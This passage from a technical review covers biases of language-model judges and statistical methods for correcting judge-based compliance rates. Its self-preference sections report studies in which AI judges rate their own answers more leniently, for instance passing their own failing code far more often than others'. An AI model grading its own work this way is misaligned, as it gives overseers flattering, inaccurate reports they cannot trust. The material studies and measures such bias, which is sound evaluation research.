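A judge that compares two answers may favour the one it reads first, regardless of content. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges for this and other biases. In each test the two answers were meant to be equally good, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer with the feature being tested, minus the share in which it picks the other answer. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference.

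Soumik tested judges for order bias using 50 pairs of identical answers. No judge's score exceeded 0.04, and Soumik concludes that this bias, a well-known problem in 2023, has become negligible.

Identical answers are an easy test, because the judge only has to notice that the texts match. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) showed Llama 3.1 8B two copies of the same text 40 times, and it called a tie every time. They then showed it 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same checklist, with each pair in both orders. It never called a tie, and in 58 pairs it chose the same position both times. Qwen2.5 14B chose the same position both times in 32 pairs, and Qwen2.5 32B in 5.

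Four models, including newer ones, also judged copies of the same answer on 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels some answers to each question as better than others. Each model did this under two sets of instructions. In seven of the eight combinations of model and instructions, the model never picked a winner. In the eighth, gpt-oss-120b picked one twice. Picking no winner in 102 tasks is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

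When the answers differed, their order seemed to matter a little. gpt-oss-120b picked the better answer in 94 of the 102 tasks in one order and 88 in the other. With stricter instructions, the counts were 94 and 83. A Qwen3.8 model's counts differed by seven and nine tasks between the two orders. Chance could explain some of this, although all four differences went in the same direction.

A judge that called everything a tie would pass the identical-answer test perfectly, so passing it doesn't show that a judge is useful. Stricter instructions raised Qwen2.5 32B's ties from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons of a better answer with a worse one, and lowered its success rate from 82% to 59%. Another Qwen model never preferred one of two identical answers in 485 further tasks, and picked the better answer in 86% of comparisons. On the tasks about following precise instructions, which are the closest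 to constraint checking, it picked the better answer only 59% of the time, or 38% with the stricter instructions.

The order of the criteria can affect a satisfied/violated verdict, as MCJudgeBench showed by rearranging its prompts. The order in which the prompt lists the permitted verdicts may also affect it. Answer order isn't a factor, because the judge reads only one answer.

In the identical-answer test, Llama 3.1 8B handled identical text perfectly but picked a winner in all 80 comparisons between two blank answers. An evaluator can run a similar check by sending the judge a blank menu, for which the correct verdicts are obvious.

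### Length and formatting

Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge that rewards thoroughness might also reward padding. To distinguish thoroughness from padding, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts. As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the uncut version at least 88% of the time, so they could recognize missing content.

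To test the effect of formatting, Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, the code chat models use for headings, bold type and bullet points.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

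Length bias differs in direction between models, although Claude's preference for brevity amounts to only six pairs out of 50. One passage in the paper says that all five judges prefer concise answers, but this seems to be left over from an earlier analysis that recorded which position won instead of which answer was longer.

Formatting had the largest effect, though this may be because Markdown is easier to read. To check, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, close to GPT-4o's 53%, while the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This human comparison was small, but readability seems unlikely to explain a rate of 97%.

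None of these tests used satisfied/violated verdicts. A judge that reads one menu has no plainer version to compare it with, and the layout doesn't affect whether almonds are allowed. Length and formatting could still affect what the judge detects. It will find lentils more easily in a bold heading than in the middle of a paragraph, and a longer menu has more places where almonds could appear. Long answers could therefore lead to more false passes on prohibitions, even if the judge has no preference for longer answers.

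In MCJudgeBench, paraphrasing or rearranging an answer changed a few per cent of verdicts. An evaluator can measure the effect of formatting more directly by removing it from a sample of answers and having the judge regrade them.

### What the countermeasures gained

Soumik compared nine ways of running each judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline. The most successful, called "Combined Budget", has the judge reason step by step and score five qualities before it picks an answer. The judge does this once with the two answers in each order, and the program records a tie if the verdicts differ.

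The table shows how often the judges matched the reference labels on two benchmarks. MT-Bench's labels are human preferences, including ties. In LLMBar, one answer is clearly better, but the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
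| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

On MT-Bench, the combined method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini Flash's by 7.5. These gains, and Claude's gain from reasoning alone, remain statistically significant after correction for Soumik's 20 comparisons. Gemini Flash with the combined method had the highest agreement of all, at about a fifteenth of Claude's cost.

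On LLMBar, the same method lowered agreement for three of the five judges, by as much as 13 points. Recording a tie when the verdicts differ can be right on MT-Bench, but it is always wrong when one answer is clearly better. Reasoning alone never lowered agreement on either benchmark.

The gains in agreement didn't come from removing the largest bias. Claude's preference for Markdown rose slightly with the combined method, from 0.68 to 0.73, but fell to 0.49 with reasoning alone. Reasoning alone also reduced Gemini Pro's preference from 0.76 to 0.60. No method reduced length bias for every judge.

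Of these methods, reasoning is the easiest to use for satisfied/violated verdicts, and it helped judges in the benchmarks of single constraints. Swapping the answers doesn't work when the judge sees only one answer. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so their bias scores may not hold for current models.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Researchers have proposed two main reasons why a judge might favour its own answers. It may recognize its own writing, or it may favour text it finds predictable, as its own usually is. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer isn't enough to show bias, because that answer may be better.

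In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate self-preference from differences in quality by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted a preference only if the model chose its own answer both times.

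As a baseline, each model also compared pairs of answers by other models. The researchers designated one answer in each pair and counted how often the model chose it in both orders. The bias is the difference between the two rates.

| Model | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
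| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference.

The baseline can't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so the baseline averages half the rate at which the judge keeps its choice when the order changes. A judge that tends to choose answers with bullet points, and uses more of them than other models do, would still appear to favour itself. Some pairs labelled equal were also unequal in quality. When three experts grouped answers from hard-to-separate cases by quality, their groups matched the equal and unequal labels about 80% of the time.

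*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how other judges rank the same answer. A preference that all the judges share, such as a liking for bullet points, therefore doesn't count as bias. All eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than the others did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family, by about as much as they favoured their own.

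Studies disagree about whether better models are less biased. Yang and colleagues found that more capable judges were no fairer and were sometimes more biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which uses reference judgements to account for quality, found that larger models had less self-preference than smaller ones. Part of the conflict may come from how Yang and colleagues count preferences. Llama 3.2 3B almost never made the same choice when the order changed, so their method couldn't detect a bias in either direction, and the model's near-zero score isn't evidence of fairness.

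Yang and colleagues had the most biased models pick the better answer on each of five qualities separately, then took the majority. This reduced the models' bias by an average of 31.5%. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, instead disguised who wrote each answer. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but paraphrasing the whole answer could reverse the effect. Rewriting is risky when the judge is checking an answer's content, because a synonym might remove what the judge has to find.

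### Self-preference in satisfied/violated verdicts

A judge can favour its own answers even when it grades them one at a time, by passing constraints that they violate. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using twelve models both to write answers and to judge them. They divided each judge's false pass rate on its own answers by its false pass rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means the judge is more lenient on its own answers.

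For simple instructions, the evidence of self-preference is fairly weak. On IFEval, where code supplies the gold labels, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most only slightly, and the paper reports only two as statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53.

The effect was much larger when judges had to predict whether a program would pass a test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. A strong coding model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues also compared programs that were about equally hard to judge. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups.

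GPT-5 overrated its own answers by four to five points out of 100 on HealthBench's medical conversations, after adjustment for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by nearly 11. The two Llama 4 judges were stricter with their own answers than with those of other models. These figures are less certain than the IFEval ones because the reference verdicts came from a majority of five judges instead of from people or code.

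Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for negative criteria, which deduct points for a fault. If the same holds for content constraints, a judge grading its own menu would be more likely to excuse prohibited almonds than missing lentils. But self-preference was comparatively weak on criteria about following instructions, so its effect on explicit constraints may be small.

The paper also tested the proposed causes. On the programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they failed to identify. This fits the recognition explanation, although other features of an output could affect both recognition and the ratio. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio was still 1.48 when Pombal and colleagues compared only the most predictable outputs.

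More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at low effort, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that isn't being tested.

### Reversing the scale

Grading scales usually give the highest number to the best answer. A judge may have learned this convention so strongly that it partly ignores a rubric that reverses it. Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks with a reversed scale, on which 1 means excellent, and used repeat runs on the normal scale as the baseline.

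In 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the scale lowered agreement more than repetition did. The other combination showed no difference. In 30 combinations, this deficit exceeded two percentage points, the margin the researchers had set for a meaningful effect.

Gemma 4 31B had the largest deficit, on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, where agreement fell from 96% to 62%. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had a bigger deficit than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks. Scores also varied across repeated runs of the same prompt. Even at temperature 0, judges repeated their exact rating between 64% and 98% of the time.

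Reversal also changed which model ranked first for two of the seven judges on BiGGen-Bench, which gives each answer its own rubric. The rankings GPT-4o mini produced before and after reversal had a Kendall's τ of only 0.29.

Averaging the two directions is a partial remedy. It raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, by at most 0.04 in Kendall's τ, but it requires twice as many judge calls.

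On news summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected when they rated consistency (whether a summary's claims match the source) and more affected when they rated coherence and relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against a text, though they note exceptions, such as safety. If they're right, judges should be steadier when checking whether a menu includes lentils than when rating its appeal.

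Kim and colleagues didn't test satisfied/violated verdicts, which have no numbers to reverse. Their results apply to evaluators who score compliance from 1 to 5, as Park does. For satisfied/violated verdicts, the closest equivalent to reversing the numbers is negating the criterion, which also produced contradictory verdicts in Han and Kim's experiment.

### Why agreement among judges proves little

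Evaluators sometimes use several judges, but the judges' agreement is a sign of accuracy only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges check menus for prohibited nuts, and each misses 20% of the menus that contain them. If their errors are independent, all three will miss 0.8% of these menus, and a majority vote will miss 10.4%. If all their errors come from failing to connect marzipan with almonds, they will miss the same menus, and the vote will still miss 20%.

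High agreement between judges can also come from averaging scores over many answers. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had an average correlation of only 0.72. The models ranged from base models to strong reasoning models, so almost any competent judge would rank them similarly. Rankings also don't show differences in strictness, such as the half-point gap between DriftBench's two judges.

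Some of the agreement came from the shared rubric. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlation fell to about 0.24. Giving the judges the same five headings, such as "content" and "style", restored 62% of the total agreement, even though each judge still wrote its own criteria under them.

In one task, a model wrote an investment pitch for a tutoring company in China. The three judges, Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.1, all overlooked that China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. When Song and colleagues had the judges recall relevant knowledge before grading, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini stayed at 9.9.

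They take the general drop in agreement after this step as proof that the earlier consensus rested on surface features. The pitch is a good example, but the general claim is weaker because each judge also wrote its own criteria in the new procedure, which lowers agreement by itself. Without human scores for the same answers, the drop doesn't show whether the new verdicts were more accurate.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with human labels in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They tested three inexpensive language models and Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On all seven sets of material with graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. The table shows four of these sets, with agreement measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

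| Material | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels | Each person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |

The essays give the clearest evidence of shared errors, because people agreed with one another much more than the judges agreed with people. People agreed so little on the dialogues that some of the judges' apparent errors there may be faults in the labels. A shared difference in strictness could also contribute, since the judges gave lower ratings than people on six of the seven sets.

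Rao and Callison-Burch then looked at the errors that Jev made with the most confidence. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected from independent errors. More expensive models from the same companies also made these errors. A second judge's agreement with a confident verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

Peng and colleagues' three frontier judges shared far fewer of their errors, but that comparison covered all errors, not only the most confident ones, and excluded ambiguous criteria. A panel of judges may therefore correct more mistakes when the criteria are clear.

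Judges' errors are correlated even when the criteria are clear. Pombal and colleagues examined 60 IFEval cases in which all twelve models had broken an instruction. The right verdict was "violated" every time, so judges could agree beyond chance only by missing the same violations. Five judges from different model families did so, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.31. A majority vote of five judges still helped on the programming tasks, where it cut GPT-5's self-preference ratio from 20 to about 4. On IFEval, none of the changes from voting was large enough to rule out chance.

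## From judge verdicts to a compliance rate

An evaluator gets a compliance rate by counting verdicts. If the judge flags 28 of 200 constraints as violated, the evaluator reports 86% compliance. That figure depends on the judge's errors as well as on the model's answers. An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of error can correct the rate, but the correction is often very imprecise.

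### How errors change the rate

Let $v$ be the true violation rate, $d$ the judge's violation detection rate and $f$ its false-fail rate. The judge flags a share $d$ of the violated constraints and a share $f$ of the satisfied ones, so the observed violation rate is

$$o = d\,v + f\,(1 - v)$$

In the invented dinner example from the beginning, 15% of the constraints were violated. The judge caught 60% of those and wrongly failed 5.9% of the rest, so the measured violation rate was 9% + 5% = 14%. This is close to the true 15% only because the 12 false passes and 10 false fails almost cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real case of partial cancellation, in a check of recommendations against a product catalogue. The judge made 24 errors, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, so they moved the rate by only four points.

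The errors cancel when $v = f/(f + 1 - d)$. The judge reports too many violations when the true rate is below this value and too few when it is above. With the error rates from SEQUOR's test, GPT-oss-120B would overstate a model's violation rate unless the model violated more than 90% of its constraints. DriftBench's judge, which missed most violations, would understate the violation rate whenever the true rate was above about 3%.

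The same judge can also overstate one model's accuracy and understate another's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates accuracy for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for models above that level.

### Working back to the true rate

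Solving the equation for $v$ gives

$$v = \frac{o - f}{d - f}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

In the human check of DriftBench, the judge flagged 5 of the 30 proposals with violations and 2 of the other 79, so $d$ is 16.7%, $f$ is 2.5% and $o$ is 6.4%. The formula returns 27.5%, which is the human figure, as it must be when the error rates come from the same proposals. It becomes useful for proposals that nobody has read. If the judge flagged 10% of a new batch, the corrected violation rate would be

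$$\frac{0.100 - 0.025}{0.167 - 0.025} \approx 0.53$$

The evaluator would have reported 90% compliance when the true figure was about 47%.

This holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in both batches. The new batch can contain more violations, but they have to be about as easy to spot as the old ones. Error rates measured on deliberately broken answers therefore shouldn't be used to correct scores on ordinary answers. The human labels also have to be right, and $d$ has to be larger than $f$. The difference $d - f$, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

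For DriftBench's judge, J is only 0.14, so each extra point in the observed rate adds about seven points to the corrected one. Other judges have done almost as badly. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, an AICET project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge feedback on high-school students' faulty Python programs. The models accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback, so J was below 0.25.

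### What small samples do to the correction

The DriftBench sample has only 30 violations, so the judge catching 5 of them is compatible with a true detection rate from about 7% to 34%. At 34%, the corrected rate for the new batch would be 24% instead of 53%. At 7%, the formula gives more than 100%, because a judge that weak would almost never flag 10% of a batch.

The false-fail rate is uncertain too. Two errors in 79 are consistent with a true rate from 0.7% to 8.8%, and those two limits would give corrected rates of 58% and 16%, respectively. The interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend combines both sources of uncertainty. With DriftBench's counts, the interval runs from about 2% to 84%, even if the new batch is unlimited in size.

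The correction can also produce impossible values. In the catalogue study, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three human labels for a set of films, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had better data to work with. Its judge looked for similar pairs among 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers. On a labelled set, the judge had detected 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others. The researchers set any result below zero to zero. To compute intervals, they redrew the error rates and the papers 10,000 times, keeping all the pairs from one paper together. An evaluator of constraints could redraw prompts in the same way, keeping all the constraints from one prompt together, because constraints on the same answer tend to succeed or fail together.

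If a judge flags nothing, there is no signal to correct, but a 0% failure rate can also occur when the program doesn't use what the judge flagged. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the pass/fail check didn't use the judge's notes or scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed or broke a hard-coded rule. Before correcting a surprising 0% failure rate, an evaluator should make sure that the program is reading the verdicts.

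### Separate corrections for required and prohibited content

Correcting the compliance rate with judge error rates pooled over required and prohibited content can give the right overall rate but the wrong rate for each kind. For example, the judge described earlier, which overlooks one relevant passage in ten, makes a model look better at leaving out nuts than at including lentils.

For lentils, this judge catches every violation and has a false-fail rate of 10%. For nuts, it catches 90% of violations and has a false-fail rate of 0%. Pooling the two gives a detection rate of 95% and a false-fail rate of 5%.

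| | Lentils required | Nuts prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| True compliance | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's figure | 81% | 91% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 84.4% | 95.6% |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 90% | 90% |

The pooled correction gets the average right but widens the false gap between requirements and prohibitions from 10 points to 11. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model handles prohibitions worse than requirements therefore needs human labels for both, with enough violations of each to estimate a separate detection rate.

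### Several constraints in one answer

False fails add up quickly under all-or-nothing scoring. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with many constraints, passes a response only if it satisfies every constraint. It also reports the share of individual constraints satisfied.

GPT-oss-120B had an 11.5% false-fail rate as a judge in SEQUOR's test. If a judge with that rate makes independent errors, an answer that satisfies all five of its constraints has a $0.885^5$, or 54%, chance of passing all five checks. With ten constraints, the chance falls to 29%. To raise it to 90% with five constraints, the false-fail rate would have to be about 2%.

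A lenient judge instead makes the score too high. In the table, the model satisfies each of five constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others. The strict judge has GPT-oss-120B's error rates. The lenient judge catches half of the violations and wrongly fails 2% of satisfied constraints.

| | Single constraints satisfied | Answers satisfying all five |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 90% | 59% |
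| Strict judge | 80% | 32% |
| Lenient judge | 93% | 70% |

The judges are 13 points apart on single constraints and 38 points apart on whole answers.

The judge's errors are probably not independent. A judge that misreads an answer's layout may wrongly fail several constraints at once. If all its false fails fell on the same answers, an answer that met all five constraints would pass 88.5% of the time, instead of the 54% expected with independent errors.

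Error rates may also change when the judge checks the whole list in one call. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues compared verdicts on a single rule with verdicts on a set of rules that included it. Judges were almost always more lenient with the set, and the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, judged that advice about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the same response against a long document containing that rule. SEQUOR's test gave judges one constraint at a time, so a judge that reads five together may have a lower false-fail rate and a lower detection rate than the judges in that test.

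An evaluator can avoid assuming independence by having people label whether each answer meets every requirement, then using those labels to estimate the judge's error rates for whole answers. Those rates apply only to requirement lists of similar length, graded in the same way.

### When a comparison of two models survives

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on two models, A and B, then

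$$o_A - o_B = (d - f)(v_A - v_B)$$

The model with fewer violations still scores better on average, as long as $d$ is larger than $f$, but the measured gap is smaller than the true one. With DriftBench's judge, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about three, which chance could easily hide.

If the judge's error rates differ between models, the comparison can come out backwards. Suppose model A puts nuts in 10% of its menus, usually in the name of a dish, and the judge detects 90% of these. Model B puts nuts in 15%, but mostly as satay sauce or marzipan, and the judge detects 40%. If the judge also wrongly fails 2% of the nut-free menus from each model, it reports violations in 10.8% of A's menus and 7.7% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 10.0% for A and 6.5% for B, which slightly widens the gap in the wrong direction.

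*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with real judges. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with an answer key. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated difference between the models in percentage points, where positive numbers favour Gemma.

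| Biology (true difference +4.8) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The 95% intervals for the first two rows lie entirely below zero, so they exclude the true difference, which is positive. With separate error rates, the intervals are so wide (−64 to +53 points for Mistral) that they barely narrow down the difference. PPI++, which uses the human labels more directly, gets the sign right but overstates the size of the difference.

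Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates, but sharing them can bias the comparison even when the difference is small. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the models were almost equally accurate, yet correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma behind by 6 to 9 points.

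These were exam questions, but a judge's error rate may also depend on the model being judged in constraint tests. Kruthof reports that in DriftBench, GPT-5.4 scored Llama's proposals 0.27 points lower than Opus did, and Claude Sonnet's 0.81 points lower. Opus may have favoured Sonnet because they are from the same family, or GPT-5.4 may have been harsh on Sonnet. The difference between the two gaps may also partly reflect how many violations each model's proposals contained.

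Comparing two sets of answers is safest when they come from the same model and differ in only one respect, such as whether the prompt includes the ban. Even then, the ban could turn obvious violations into subtle ones that the judge misses, in which case the number of flagged menus would fall by more than the number of actual violations.

### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of estimating the judge's error rates, an evaluator can estimate how far its overall count is off. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. People label a random sample of the answers, and the evaluator adds the gap between the human and the judge's violation rates in that sample to the judge's rate on all the answers:

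$$v_{\text{PPI}} = o + (h - o_L)$$

Here $h$ is the violation rate people found in the sample, and $o_L$ is the judge's rate in the same sample. In DriftBench's sample, people found violations in 27.5% of cases and the judge in 6.4%, a gap of 21 points. If the judge flagged 10% of a new batch, PPI would add this gap and give 31%, far below the Rogan-Gladen estimate of 53%.

The two estimates differ because the methods make different assumptions. PPI requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under test. If they are, the difference between 6.4% and 10% is just chance. Rogan-Gladen assumes only that the judge's error rates stay the same, so the new batch can contain more violations. Lee and colleagues prefer it because evaluators often reuse an old labelled set on new material.

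When the labels do come from a random sample, PPI is more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that its variance is lower than Rogan-Gladen's in large samples. They also analyse PPI++, which gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

$$v_{\text{PPI++}} = h + \lambda\,(o - o_L)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the human rate alone, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI. The table shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, that their variance formulas give for two judges, assuming each judge has graded an unlimited number of answers.

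| Method | Dinner example, 200 human labels | DriftBench, 109 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.9 | ±8.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.4 | ±31 |
| PPI | ±4.6 | ±8.5 |
| PPI++ | ±4.1 | ±8.1 |

In both cases, Rogan-Gladen does worse than using the human labels alone. With PPI++, the judge in the dinner example makes 200 human labels as informative as about 290. DriftBench's judge adds the equivalent of about eight human-labelled proposals to the 109 that people labelled, no matter how many more it grades.

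Lee and colleagues also compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with using human labels alone. On votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Limiting how bad the judge can be

With few human labels, estimates of $d$ and $f$ can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by restricting both rates to plausible ranges. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, chooses the values of $v$, $d$ and $f$ that make all the human and judge labels most probable, with $d$ and $f$ limited to those ranges.

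The ranges come from the labelled sample. The method starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, updates on the counts, and keeps the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. DriftBench's 5 detections in 30 would limit $d$ to between about 11% and 27%. More labels would narrow the range.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A second version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. After taking square roots, these results mean that the typical error shrank by up to about 5% and 16%.

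However, if the range excludes the true error rate, the estimate will be biased, and more data from the judge won't fix that. When violations are rare, accuracy matters more for the false-fail rate $f$ than for $d$. If 10% of constraints are violated, a one-point mistake in $f$ shifts the estimate nine times as much as a one-point mistake in $d$, because there are nine satisfied constraints for each violated one. An evaluator could group content constraints into requirements and prohibitions as well as by confidence, although Shen and colleagues didn't test this.

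### Judges that can abstain

People could also decide the cases where the judge is least certain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a way to do this for factual answers while limiting the error rate of the verdicts left to the judge.

The evaluator first chooses a maximum error rate, such as 20%. A program then uses a labelled set to look for an uncertainty threshold below which the judge's error rate is probably under that maximum. To do this, it compares the maximum with an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the raw rate. If the judge is too uncertain about a new answer, it searches the web and tries again under a second threshold. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains.

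Strict error limits require a lot of labelled data. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong, an evaluator needs at least 59 accepted verdicts in the labelled set, all correct. At the 20% limit, without searching, Qwen3-14B accepted about 45% of its verdicts on one set of trivia questions. The search recovered many of the others, so the method covered substantially more answers than a judge that could only accept or abstain.

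For constraint checking, the evaluator would need to set a minimum detection rate as well as a limit on total errors. If 10% of menus contain nuts, a judge that confidently passes every menu meets the 20% limit but catches none of the violations.

Leaving out the abstentions would also bias the compliance rate, because the uncertain menus are probably the ones with pesto or an unnamed sauce. Instead, people can label a random sample of the uncertain menus. If the judge gives a verdict on 80% of the menus and 5% of those violate the ban, while people find violations in 30% of the sample from the other 20%, the estimated overall violation rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%.

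### How many answers people should label, and which

Without a judge, people need to label about 200 randomly chosen answers to estimate a violation rate near 15% with a margin of ±5 points. Using PPI++ with the judge from the dinner example would reduce that to about 135.

Measuring the detection rate takes more labels, because only violations count towards it. To estimate a detection rate of 60% to within ten percentage points, an evaluator needs about 92 violations. To find that many in a random sample, the evaluator would have to label about 600 constraints if 15% are violated, and about 3,000 if 3% are.

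Sampling flagged and passed answers separately, then weighting the results, is better than labeling only the flagged answers, which is easier but can't reveal the violations the judge missed. Suppose the judge from the dinner example checks 1,000 menus for nuts and flags 140. People label 100 menus from each group and find nuts in 64 of the flagged ones and 7 of the passed ones.

| | Menus | Violations in 100 labelled | Estimated violations in all |
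|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 64 | 90 |
| Passed | 860 | 7 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 150 |

The estimated violation rate is 15%, and the judge caught 90 of 150 violations, or 60%. Without the weights, the same labels would give a violation rate of 36% and a detection rate of 90%, because flagged menus make up half of the labelled set but only 14% of all menus.

The estimate of the overall rate is more precise when most of the labels go to the passed menus. Labelling about 150 passed and 50 flagged menus would give a margin of ±4.0 points, compared with ±4.5 for an equal split. Each violation found among the passed menus represents several unlabelled ones, so chance affects the estimate more there. Even if people label 100 passed menus and find no nuts, up to about 3% of the passed menus (26 of the 860) could still contain them.

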